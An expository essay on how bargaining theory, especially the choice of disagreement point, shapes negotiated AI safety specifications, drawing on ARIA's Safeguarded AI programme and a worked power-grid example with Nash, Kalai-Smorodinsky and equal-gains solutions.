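# Disagreement points and bargaining power in negotiating AI safety specifications

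## What parties bargain over when they set an AI safety specification

A safety specification is a formal statement of what an AI system must or must not bring about. Often it is a cap on the probability of a harm. For example, the software that runs a chemical plant might have to keep the yearly chance of a toxic release below one in a million. Engineers can write down such a cap and, with enough effort, check whether a system meets it, but they can't determine what the number should be. The company that runs the plant and the people who live beside it will seldom choose the same one.

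If the parties must agree on a number for the specification, they are bargaining. "The Bargaining Problem", published by John Nash in 1950, introduced a mathematical theory of bargaining. The theory derives an agreement from the set of agreements open to the parties and what each party gets if they reach none. Economists call this second input the disagreement point, and here it is called the fallback point. It matters because nobody has a reason to sign a deal that leaves them worse off than no deal, and because a party that can live comfortably without an agreement can hold out for more.

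### Proving that an AI system meets a specification

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, responds to the limits of ordinary testing. Evaluators put a finite list of questions to a model and estimate how often its answers are unsafe, or they ask skilled users to provoke the worst answers they can. Both methods can uncover problems, but a clean result tells them little about the prompts nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that holds across a whole family of plausible starting conditions, with a stated upper limit on the probability that things go wrong. He and co-authors including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell call methods of this kind "guaranteed safe AI".

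The approach needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of the part of the world in which the AI system will act. For a power grid, it would cover demand, weather, generators, lines and how faults spread. Human experts audit it because every later guarantee depends on its accuracy.

The specification constrains what happens inside the world model, so it can refer to blackouts or injuries, which a rule about only the AI system's inputs and outputs could not. Dalrymple's example is an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing.

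The verifier checks a proof that the AI system, placed in the world model, meets the specification. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but the proof comes with a certificate, a record detailed enough for a simple program to confirm each step. A powerful but untrusted AI system can therefore search for the proof, while people rely only on the simple checker. Dalrymple also allows weaker certificates, which rest on randomised estimates that become exact only in the limit. If verification of the main controller fails while the system is running, a more cautious backup controller takes over.

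Parties can disagree about the proof, the world model, or the acceptable level of risk, but these disagreements differ in kind. Whether a proof is flawed doesn't depend on who checks it. Disputes about the world model are mostly disputes of fact, which better data can narrow, although Dalrymple concedes in a note that a model of something like crime can hide bias in its parameters and its structure. Measurement can't settle how much blackout risk is acceptable, because that depends on who pays for the precautions and who loses power.

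The choice of specification matters more as verifiers get stronger. Ammann observes in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that replaced Dalrymple's in May 2026, that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Dalrymple had already warned that a recipe for AI systems that provably obey arbitrary specifications will also work for specifications on which some of the affected people had no say. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda, similarly separates specification from verification, covering them in different sections of the same chapter (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Specification defines a system's purpose, and verification assesses whether the system works as specified. The 2025 edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describes human disagreement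 about how AI should behave as fundamentally unsolvable and recommends methods for managing it, including voting and other tools of social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

Even companies in the same business appear to disagree in this way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the leading AI developers set the danger thresholds in their safety frameworks ad hoc and with little justification, and that the thresholds differ in scope, precision and even the kinds of risk they address. These thresholds are commitments about dangerous capabilities and come with no proofs, so they are only a rough guide to how parties would negotiate formal specifications. But if firms with similar interests differ this much, a firm and its neighbours will probably differ more.

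### What ARIA asked for

In October 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for "Technical Area 1.4", the part of the programme concerned with society rather than software, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. In one of the call's five groups of open problems, "quantitative bargaining solutions", ARIA wanted to know which social choice mechanisms or bargaining solutions could best handle "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences".

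The call gives two examples of possible answers. A team could combine several parties' reach-avoid specifications, which require a system to reach some states while staying out of others, into a single score for each course of events. Or a team could map the available trade-offs with multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems on several goals at once, and then find the policy that implements "the bargaining solution" in a reasonable number of steps. There are several bargaining solutions, however, and the standard ones all need a fallback point, which is what happens if talks fail. Without it, a team could map every trade-off between safety and cost but could not say which one the parties should pick.

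ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six projects among the teams it chose. Five deal with topics such as AI that follows the law, public deliberation about specifications, and safety checks that preserve privacy. The sixth, *Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems* (ASPAI), is the closest to the bargaining question. It is led by Markus Brill and listed at the University of Warwick, and its other members are Niclas Boehmer, Paul Goldberg, Davide Grossi, Jobst Heitzig and Wesley Holliday. ASPAI aims to elicit people's views on acceptable risk and combine them into specifications for Dalrymple's kind of system. One result, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), gives groups of people the power to block options, so it needs no fallback point.

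ARIA has since cancelled the £18 million it had set aside for training AI systems, moved the money into tools for modelling and proof, and shifted the programme's applications towards cybersecurity. It left existing contracts in the tools area, including ASPAI's, unchanged, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Ammann still asks for quantitative bargaining solutions, and adds that they should work with partial or uncertain information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk. A second phase of Technical Area 1.4, with a further £1 million for studying the effects on society, was due to open around late 2026, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page so far lists only a cybersecurity call as open.

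None of the documents that define this work, neither the 2024 call nor either version of the thesis, specifies a fallback point, meaning what the parties will be left with if they fail to agree. That might be the old control room with its human staff, a new AI system with no certificate, or a regulator's ruling. Two ideas in the documents are easy to mistake for a fallback point. The first is the "do-nothing counterfactual" against which Ammann, like Dalrymple, measures harm. It is what would have happened had the AI controller stayed idle, and a verifier uses it to decide which harms to count against the controller. The second is the backup controller, which runs only after the parties have agreed on a specification and the main controller has failed to meet it.

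### A power grid and two parties

One example illustrates these ideas throughout. An electricity company, the operator, wants to let an AI controller balance its grid. Grid balancing is one of the uses Dalrymple and Ammann have in mind, but the parties, numbers and payoffs below are made up.

The operator and the local residents must agree on a single number, the strictness x, which lies between 0 and 1. The specification then caps the yearly probability of a major blackout at 10^-(2+2x). The cap is 1 in 100 at x = 0 and 1 in 10,000 at x = 1, and each increase of 0.5 in x makes it ten times tighter. One number is enough to show how bargaining works, though a real negotiation would cover more. ARIA's call, for example, mentions societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents occur against how many people they kill.

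A payoff is a number that measures how much a party values an outcome. Here the operator's payoff is 1 − x² and the residents' payoff is 2x − x².

| Strictness x | Cap on yearly blackout risk | Operator's payoff | Residents' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 1 |

The formulas reflect a plausible pattern in which early precautions burden the operator little and help the residents a lot, while the last ones burden the operator a lot and help the residents little. Tightening the cap from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the operator's payoff by 0.25 and raises the residents' by 0.75. Tightening it again to 1 in 10,000 lowers the operator's payoff by 0.75 and raises the residents' by 0.25.

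The feasible set contains every combination of payoffs that a specification or a lottery over specifications would produce. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) considers a lottery that sends 90% of a service's traffic to a capable but risky AI model and 10% to a more robust one, which may satisfy every party's limit on overall risk. In the grid example, a fair coin toss between x = 0 and x = 1 gives each party an expected payoff of 0.5, but both would prefer x = 0.5, which gives each of them 0.75.

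The Pareto frontier is the part of the feasible set in which no party can gain without another losing. With the operator's payoff on the horizontal axis and the residents' on the vertical, the frontier starts at (1, 0), where x = 0. It first climbs almost straight up, because a slight tightening barely lowers the operator's payoff. It then bends left through (0.75, 0.75), where x = 0.5, flattens out, and ends at (0, 1), where x = 1. The slope gives the rate at which the residents gain as the operator loses, which is (1 − x)/x units for each small unit of payoff the operator gives up. That is nine units at x = 0.1, one at x = 0.5 and a ninth of a unit at x = 0.9. The curve bulges outwards from the straight line between its ends, which represents lotteries between the two extreme specifications.

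Every x from 0 to 1 lies on this frontier, so the two parties need a rule beyond efficiency to pick a point. The most studied rules in economics all start from the fallback point, a pair of payoffs d₁ for the operator and d₂ for the residents. Textbooks usually include this point in the feasible set, since the parties can always agree to go without a deal, but including it doesn't change the frontier.

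### Three ways to pick a point

An agreement would give the operator a payoff of u₁ and the residents a payoff of u₂. Their gains from agreeing are u₁ − d₁ and u₂ − d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs if they don't agree.

The Nash solution is the feasible outcome, with no party below its fallback, that maximises the product of the gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

With more than two parties, the product includes each party's gain. Lopsided deals score poorly because a gain near zero for one party pulls the whole product towards zero. At the chosen point on a smooth frontier such as this one, a small change in the specification would raise one party's gain by the same percentage as it lowered the other's. Nash derived the formula from a few conditions. The most disputed is that removing options the parties would not have chosen anyway should not change the agreement.

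The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, also looks at what each party could have hoped for. Let m₁ be the highest payoff that the operator could get while the residents still receive at least d₂, and define m₂ the same way for the residents. The solution is the frontier point at which each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain:

(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂)

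The equal-gains solution, which Kalai developed in 1977, ignores these hopes and raises both parties by the same amount:

u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂

When exactly equal gains would waste something that some party could have had, or when there are many parties, the parties can instead make the smallest gain as large as possible.

To illustrate the formulas, suppose the fallback point is (0, 0), so that failed talks would leave each party as badly off as the specification it likes least. The Nash product is then (1 − x²)(2x − x²), which peaks at x = 0.5 with a value of 0.5625. The largest possible gain is 1 for each party, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 75% of it, also at x = 0.5. Equal gains require 1 − x² = 2x − x², which again gives x = 0.5, a cap of 1 in 1,000. The three rules agree because this frontier and fallback point are symmetric between the parties. They give different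 answers once either becomes asymmetric.

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that Nash's rule can leave a party worse off when the available agreements improve for that party, which could happen when safety technology advances. Suppose a second negotiation has payoffs written as (operator, residents), a fallback point at (0, 0), and a frontier made of straight lines from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) and from there to (1, 0). The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). A cheaper safety technique then expands the frontier to a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7). For every operator payoff above zero, the residents could now have more than before, yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7) and their payoff falls. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions, both parties' payoffs rise to about 0.77. A defender of Nash's rule can reply that the new technique made the residents' concessions much more valuable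 to the operator, and that a rule that weighs gains proportionally should respond to that. Residents might not find this persuasive, since safety became cheaper and they ended up with less.

### Why the scales are arbitrary

In the standard theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, the residents' payoff of 0.75 at x = 0.5 means only that they would find a certain cap of 1 in 1,000 exactly as good as a lottery with a 75% chance of the strictest specification and a 25% chance of the loosest. Multiplying all the residents' payoffs by 2, or adding 5 to each, would give numbers that represent the same choices between gambles. The zero and the unit of a payoff scale are therefore conventions, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Dalrymple uses this freedom in an appendix that models the race between AI developers, giving an accident the payoff 0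 and a won race with a safe outcome the payoff 1, and remarks that nothing is lost by doing so.

A bargaining rule that respects this freedom should pick the same specification whichever scale a party uses. Moving the zero doesn't affect any of the three solutions, because it shifts a party's payoff and its fallback by the same amount and leaves the gain unchanged. Changing the unit affects only the equal-gains solution. Doubling the residents' payoffs doubles the Nash product at every x, so its peak does not move, and the factor of 2 cancels in the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula. It does not cancel in the equal-gains formula. With the fallback still at (0, 0), the condition becomes 1 − x² = 2(2x − x²), and the solution drops from x = 0.5 to x ≈ 0.27. The blackout cap loosens from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 340, although nobody's preferences have changed. On the original scales, the operator now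 gets 0.93 and the residents 0.46.

Whether this counts against the equal-gains solution depends on where the numbers come from. If each party reports its satisfaction on a private scale, the reports can't be meaningfully compared. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* starts from this situation, with each stakeholder judging an AI deployment on its own scale, and avoids comparisons by asking only for a yes or no to each proposal. But parties to a safety negotiation sometimes share a unit, such as expected deaths or hours without power. A gain of ten hours then means the same for everyone, and no party may double its own figures. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would ignore such a doubling, which here looks more like a flaw, because they treat a company's modest saving and a neighbourhood's hospital supply as equally important once each is measured on its own scale.

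In the grid example, both scales run from 0 for a party's worst specification to 1 for its best. This scaling implicitly assumes that the whole range of caps matters as much to the operator as to the residents. The equal-gains results depend on that assumption, but the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky results do not.

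## How the fallback point moves the agreed specification

The grid example has so far used a fallback of (0, 0) for when talks fail, which keeps the arithmetic easy. The fallback could be different even if the operator and the residents ranked every blackout cap as before, and they would then usually settle on a different cap.

The fallback has this influence partly because, as Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, an agreement needs everyone's consent, but a single refusal triggers the fallback. This limits x to specifications that both parties like at least as much as the fallback. Because all three bargaining rules measure gains from the fallback, the fallback can also change the result when it rules out no specifications.

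### The Nash condition for any fallback

Let the fallback be (a, b), where a is the operator's payoff and b is the residents'. The Nash solution is the x that maximises

(1 − x² − a) × (2x − x² − b)

If the parties tighten the cap slightly, the operator's payoff falls at the rate 2x and the residents' payoff rises at the rate 2 − 2x. The product peaks where these two effects cancel:

2x(2x − x² − b) = (2 − 2x)(1 − x² − a)

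Rearranging gives

(1 − x)/x = (2x − x² − b) / (1 − x² − a)

The left side is the slope of the frontier, and the right side is the residents' gain over the fallback divided by the operator's gain. If the residents' fallback improves, their gain from any given deal shrinks, and so does the right side. The left side must then shrink too, so x rises and the cap tightens.

Multiplying everything out gives an equation that a calculator can solve:

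2x³ − 3x² − (1 − a − b)x + (1 − a) = 0

The equal-gains solution is simpler, because x² drops out of the condition and leaves x = (1 − a + b)/2. If this value falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the parties take the nearer endpoint. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has no short formula, because the fallback also changes the most each party could get.

### Three fallbacks, three caps

Here are three things that could happen if the operator and the residents fail to agree. The first is the status quo, in which the old control room stays. This is expensive for the operator and fairly safe for the residents, with payoffs of 0.2 to the operator and 0.6 to the residents. The second is random dictatorship, in which a coin toss decides who sets the cap alone. This is the earlier lottery between x = 0 and x = 1, which is worth 0.5 to each party. The third is the worst case, a grid collapse, with payoffs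 of −1 to the operator and −3 to the residents.

The negative numbers mean both parties would rather accept any cap under negotiation than see the grid collapse. For the residents, −3 means the loosest cap is as good as a gamble with a 75% chance of the strictest cap and a 25% chance of collapse.

| Fallback point | Payoffs (operator, residents) | Nash x | Kalai-Smorodinsky x | Equal-gains x | Blackout cap under Nash |
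|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.70 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Random dictatorship | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Worst case | (−1, −3) | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0 | about 1 in 490 |

Moving the fallback from the status quo to the worst case raises the permitted risk of a major blackout, even though the parties, their preferences and the available specifications stay the same. The risk becomes about three and a half times as high under the Nash solution and 25 times as high under equal gains, where it rises from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 100.

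The status quo helps the residents because it is more tolerable for them than for the operator. They would refuse any x below 0.37, and the operator would refuse any x above 0.89. The Nash solution raises the residents' payoff by 0.26 over their fallback, to 0.86, and the operator's by 0.42, to 0.62. Because the residents have less to gain from a deal, they get a cap closer to the one they want.

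The residents get the least protection when the fallback is the worst case, even though they then have the most to fear if talks fail. Both parties would still accept any x, so the change comes entirely from how the rules measure gains. Any deal saves the residents from −3 and so gives them a gain of at least 3, whereas the operator can never gain more than 2. Equal gains are therefore impossible without waste. The equal-gains rule then raises the smaller gain as far as possible. That gain is always the operator's, so the result is the operator's favourite cap.

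Changing the fallback can also reverse a choice between two fixed options. A small numerical example comes from debates about "deep democracy", the idea that collective decisions should respond to every person's values and not only to a majority's. One worldview cares about everyone's suffering in proportion to its amount, and a second cares mainly about its own locality and is largely indifferent to immense suffering elsewhere. Measured from the status quo, option A is worth 2 to the first worldview and 10 to the second, and option B is worth 4 and 6. The Nash products are 20 for A and 24 for B, so B wins.

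The choice changes when the same options are measured from the worst possible outcome, which is catastrophic for the first worldview and only slightly bad for the second. The gains become 10,002 and 12 for A, and 10,004 and 8 for B. The products are about 120,000 and 80,000, so A wins. The first worldview still prefers B by 2 units, but that difference hardly affects the product when its gains are about 10,000. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules also switch from B to A, if each chooses the option in which the worse-off party does best by that rule's measure.

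The reversal is slightly smaller if the two worldviews can agree on a gamble between the options. The Nash solution is then a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of B when the fallback is the status quo, and A for certain when the fallback is the worst outcome.

### Adding up the payoffs instead

The parties could avoid the issue by choosing the specification with the largest total payoff, which economists call the utilitarian rule. In the grid example the total is

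(1 − x²) + (2x − x²) = 1 + 2x − 2x²

which peaks at x = 0.5, a cap of 1 in 1,000. Measuring from a fallback subtracts the same amount, a + b, from the total at every x, so the peak stays put. The answer is 0.5 for all three fallbacks in the table. In the case of the two worldviews, the sum favours A from either starting point.

But the rule may then recommend a deal that someone would refuse. Suppose the old control room were safer and the fallback were (0.2, 0.8). At x = 0.5 the residents would get 0.75, less than the 0.8 they would get by walking out. Kıbrıs notes that this can be fixed by considering only agreements that leave nobody below their fallback. In the grid example, this moves x to 0.55, the loosest cap the residents would accept, so the fallback does affect the result.

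A plain sum also requires payoffs that are comparable between people. Doubling the residents' payoffs changes none of their choices, but it moves the sum's peak to x = 0.67 and tightens the cap to about 1 in 2,200. The same doubling loosened the cap under equal gains. Residents would want to exaggerate their payoffs if they expected a sum and understate them if they expected equal gains.

The Nash solution needs no such comparison because the fallback determines how much each party's payoff counts. The condition derived above is also the condition for maximising a weighted sum of payoffs in which each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain over the fallback. With the status quo as the fallback, a unit of payoff to the residents counts about 1.6 times as much as a unit to the operator. With the worst case, a unit to the operator counts about 1.9 times as much as a unit to the residents. A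 plain sum requires some other justification for equal weights, such as a shared unit.

Another option is to put everyone's payoffs on a standard scale before adding them, as the grid example does with its scales from 0 to 1. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers this approach for agents who cannot communicate but might still benefit from taking one another's goals into account. He argues against it because it can leave some agents worse off than they would be without any compromise, as happens to the residents with a fallback of 0.8. He prefers a bargaining solution, but that requires deciding what the agents would do by default, a question he leaves open.

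### When one party's fallback improves

A party's fallback is a good measure of its bargaining strength only if improving the fallback helps that party. William Thomson examined this in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) by raising one party's fallback while holding the feasible set and the other parties' fallbacks fixed. The best-known solutions all give that party a higher payoff, but they don't always meet the stronger requirement that no other party gains.

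The grid example illustrates the first result. When the residents' status quo payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and the operator's stays at 0.2, the Nash x rises from 0.62 to 0.66, the Kalai-Smorodinsky x from 0.61 to 0.65, and the equal-gains x from 0.70 to 0.75. The residents' payoff from the agreement rises by less than their fallback does. Under Nash it rises by 0.03.

A better fallback does not always change the agreed specification. The straight-line frontier used earlier to illustrate Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection has a corner at (0.75, 0.75), which is the Nash solution when the fallback is (0, 0). If the operator's fallback rises to 0.1, the Nash solution stays at the corner, because moving in either direction would make one party lose too much relative to what the other gains. The fallback therefore matters most when the parties can trade safety against cost smoothly, and less when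 one specification is a natural compromise.

The stronger requirement matters only when there are at least three parties, since with two parties on the frontier, one party's gain is always the other's loss. *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (Bossert, 1994) reports Thomson's findings that with three or more parties, the equal-gains solution meets the requirement but the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions do not.

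A party can benefit when another party's fallback improves. For example, a hospital with payoff x and a fallback of 0 could join the grid negotiation. If the operator's fallback is 0.2 and the residents' is 0.6, the three-party Nash solution is x = 0.67. When the residents' fallback rises to 0.7, the solution becomes x = 0.70. The hospital gains although its own fallback hasn't changed, because it and the residents both prefer a higher x.

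The strict equal-gains solution prevents a party from benefiting when another party's fallback rises, because the gain that all of them can share falls. But it can also waste benefits. In the grid example with a fallback of (0.2, 0.6, 0), each party would gain 0.31. Since x = 0.7 would give the hospital 0.7 without making anyone worse off, the parties would have to throw away more than half of the hospital's benefit. If they avoid this waste and only make the smallest gain as large as possible, the guarantee no longer holds, and the hospital's 0.70 rises to 0.75 when the residents' fallback improves.

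Bossert extends the idea to a shift of bargaining power, in which one party's fallback rises and another's falls. He requires that no bystander gain more than the winner or lose more than the loser. With three or more parties, only the strict equal-gains solution meets this requirement together with three standard conditions: small changes in the problem cause only small changes in the agreement, no party ends up below its fallback, and no other feasible outcome would be better for everyone. Because the requirement compares one party's gains with another's, it assumes that gains are comparable across parties, which the Nash solution does not.

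Economists have also used changes in the fallback to justify the Nash solution. In *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* (1991), Peters and van Damme derive it without the disputed condition that removing unchosen options should not change the agreement. Their main condition is that moving the fallback partway towards the agreement should leave the agreement unchanged.

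Suppose the operator and the residents, starting from the status quo, have provisionally settled on the Nash solution of x = 0.62. They then agree that if talks break down, a coin toss will choose between the old control room and the provisional deal. The new fallback lies halfway between the two, so both parties' gains from the deal halve. The ratio between the gains stays the same, and the Nash solution is still x = 0.62. Equal gains would also stay equal after halving. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution shifts slightly, from 0.612 to 0.615, because the new fallback changes what each party could hope for. An interim arrangement meant to guard against deadlock could therefore alter the final cap.

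### When nobody knows the fallback

Parties to a safety negotiation may not know what will happen if they fail to agree. A regulator might impose its own cap, for instance, or do nothing. Thomson and Chun (1990) study this problem in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, explain a condition that Thomson, Chun and others have studied, which requires every party to be at least as willing to settle now, based on expected payoffs, as to wait until the uncertainty is resolved.

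Suppose the fallback in the grid example is equally likely to be (0, 0) or (0.2, 0.6), and a ruling next month will settle which. If the parties negotiate now, they use the average, (0.1, 0.3), and the Nash solution gives the operator 0.70 and the residents 0.795. If they wait, the operator expects 0.68 and the residents expect 0.803. The residents therefore slightly prefer to wait, and they would also prefer to wait under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

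Under equal gains, both parties prefer to settle now. The operator gets 0.64, against an expected 0.63 if they wait, and the residents get 0.84, against 0.83. This holds for any pair of possible fallbacks because a lottery over the two later agreements is feasible today and gives both parties the same gain over the average fallback. The best equal-gains deal today must therefore be at least as good as that lottery.

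The Nash solution does better on some weaker conditions. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, identifies a family of solutions that satisfy a set of conditions for uncertain fallbacks. The family includes the Nash solution, the equal-gains solution, and the Kalai-Rosenthal solution, a relative of Kalai-Smorodinsky. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, explains that Kalai and Rosenthal instead measure each party's hopes by the best payoff in the whole feasible set, including deals that the other party would refuse. For the grid's status quo fallback, that gives x = 0.59 instead of 0.61.

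Cautious parties might care more about their worst outcome than their average one. Bossert and Peters consider parties who judge an uncertain negotiation by the smaller of their possible gains. Suppose the fallback will be either (0.2, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.2). Under the Nash solution, each party gains 0.42 in one case and 0.26 in the other, so its smaller gain is 0.26. Under the equal-gains solution, each party gains 0.31 in both cases, so both do better by this measure.

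Bossert and Peters prove that only a rule that follows a fixed path can never be improved on in this way. The parties start at the fallback and move along the path, on which nobody's gain falls, until they reach the frontier. The path for equal gains is a straight diagonal line. Other paths would favour one party, so caution alone doesn't require equal gains. If the parties are optimists who judge by the larger of their possible gains, no rule passes the corresponding test.

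## The status quo as the fallback point

People usually assume that if talks fail, everything stays as it is. In the grid example, the old control room keeps running, which is worth 0.2 to the operator and 0.6 to the residents. This fallback is appealing because nobody can end up worse off than today without agreeing to it. Taking part is therefore rational for both parties, since at worst they lose the time they spend talking. The parties also know more about the status quo than about any other possible fallback. The residents have lived with the old control room for years, and its blackout record is available.

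### The argument from unanimous consent

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave this idea its best-known defence in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They start from a situation with no collective action and ask which decision rule a self-interested person would choose for the group. Any rule short of unanimity can put that person in the minority, bearing costs that others voted for. They call these external costs, the term economists also use for the costs that pollution imposes on others.

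The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* gives the example of an oil pool that many owners have the right to drill. Each owner's drilling imposes costs on the others, so all of them might welcome a joint limit. But if a majority sets the quotas, an owner with more modern equipment than most may get a quota that suits the others better than him. He may still prefer this to unlimited drilling, but the decision he opposed still imposes a cost on him. Only a rule that requires everyone's consent reduces this cost to zero.

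A unanimity rule can still allow changes that hurt some people directly, because the winners can compensate the losers. Suppose smoke from a factory fouls the homes around it. Buchanan and Tullock argue that if the smoke does more harm than it would cost to stop, some scheme will win everyone's support, such as a tax on the homeowners that pays for the factory's smoke-abatement equipment. If no scheme could win everyone's support, even if bargaining took no money or effort, they conclude that there was no real external cost.

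In this scheme the homeowners pay the factory, because the status quo includes the smoke. If the factory had needed their permission to start, it would have had to pay them. Unanimity protects people against changes for the worse, but it does little for those who start out badly off. Philosophers such as John Rawls and David Gauthier disagree about whether existing starting points deserve this protection.

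The argument also depends on whose consent counts. Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes unanimity within any group that chooses to act together from unanimity of the whole political body, and attributes the second version to Buchanan and Tullock. The second version fits the grid better, because the operator could sign a contract with 500 willing households but a blackout would also hit their neighbours.

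The political scientist Douglas Rae (1975) rejected the ideal of consensual decision as logically unattainable and argued that people can't escape some vulnerability to the authority of others. For example, a resident who dislikes the grid's old control room never consented to it. If one neighbour can block its replacement, she lives under a system she objects to because of someone else's decision.

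### Three things called the status quo

"Status quo" can mean what the parties have today, what they will have if talks fail, or what they would have had without the AI system. In the grid example, these meanings give different caps.

Today's payoffs are 0.2 for the operator and 0.6 for the residents. The forecast without a deal covers the coming years. Suppose experienced engineers are retiring and solar power is making the grid harder to balance by hand, so that within two years the control room will be worth only 0.1 to the operator and 0.2 to the residents. In a world without this AI system, the operator would never have expected an AI controller and would have trained new engineers. That would have cost the operator more and kept the residents safer, with payoffs of, say, 0.1 and 0.7.

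| Meaning of "status quo" | Payoffs (operator, residents) | Nash x | Kalai-Smorodinsky x | Equal-gains x | Blackout cap under Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's payoffs | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.70 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Forecast without a deal | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| World without this AI system | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.80 | about 1 in 2,300 |

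In bargaining theory, the fallback is what the parties get if they fail to agree, so it should be the forecast rather than the snapshot of today's payoffs. But only the snapshot guarantees that nobody ends up worse off than today. With the forecast as the fallback, an operator that could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer might propose x = 0.11, a cap of about 1 in 160. The residents would do no worse by accepting than by refusing, although they would get 0.2 instead of today's 0.6. Today's payoffs can serve as the fallback only if something holds them in place, such as a law that makes the operator maintain the control room.

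*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models humans and an AI system bargaining over shares of a joint gain. Each side has a baseline payoff, which determines whether it has gained, and a separate disagreement payoff, which determines whether it accepts. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, the agreement approaches the share the AI most prefers among those that humans would accept over disagreement. Humans could accept such a share and still fall below their baseline.

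Forecasting what would happen without an agreement is harder than describing the current situation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines when two states would keep an agreement that restrains a race to build advanced AI. It cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Because those answers allow for the possibility that states cooperate, the paper assumes a chance of at least 10% if they don't. It then finds that neither state would gain by defecting unless it believed that doing so gave it more than a 74% chance of winning the race.

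That threshold matches a simple calculation in which cooperation is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0, since 0.9 × 1.5 × 0.74 is about 1. With the survey's 5% chance of catastrophe, the threshold would be 70%. The direction of the adjustment makes sense, but its size is a judgement, and parties with different interests could defend different sizes.

### If the old grid deteriorates during the talks

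The fallback can also change during negotiations. Suppose the old control room declines from (0.2, 0.6) today to (0.15, 0.4) after one year and (0.1, 0.2) after two. The Nash x falls from 0.62 to 0.56 and then to 0.52, and the cap loosens from 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 1,300 and then 1 in 1,100. The decline hurts the residents more than the operator, so they become more eager for a deal and get a looser cap. If overtime bills instead reduced the operator's payoff to 0 and the residents' payoff stayed at 0.6, x would rise to 0.66 and the cap would tighten to about 1 in 2,100.

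The operator may therefore gain by stalling. Suppose any agreement will end on a fixed date twenty years from now, and each party's total payoff is the sum of its yearly payoffs. If the parties settle today, the operator gets 0.62 a year, or 12.3 in total. If it stalls for two years, it gets 0.2 in the first year, 0.15 in the second and 0.73 a year for the remaining eighteen, or 13.4 in total. The residents' total falls from 17.1 to 14.9.

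The parties could remove this incentive by freezing the fallback at its value on the day talks open. As long as the old grid gets worse for both of them, the frozen fallback still produces a deal that each prefers to walking away. If the grid unexpectedly improved, the deal could be one that someone would refuse.

### A baseline inside the specification

Parties who agree on a fallback point can still disagree about the baseline for measuring harm, because the specification may include a baseline of its own. For example, ARIA's 2024 thesis uses a do-nothing counterfactual to exclude harms that would have happened anyway. Requiring a system to limit the remaining harms is a weaker demand than requiring it to make everyone better off than they would be without AI. No system can meet the stronger demand if some parties want others harmed.

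To apply this baseline to the grid, a verifier would compare two versions of each possible year in the world model, one with the controller active and one with it idle. Weather, demand and equipment faults would be the same in both.

Suppose the model covers 10,000 equally likely years. The AI controller has a major blackout in 20 of them. The old control room would have blackouts in 30, including 15 of the AI controller's 20. Only the 5 blackouts that the old control room would have avoided count, so the measured risk is 1 in 2,000, although residents face a blackout risk of 1 in 500. Now suppose the control room deteriorates and would have blackouts in 100 of the years, including 19 of the AI controller's 20. The measured risk falls to 1 in 10,000. The AI controller is the same and residents lose power just as often, but the system now meets the strictest cap under negotiation.

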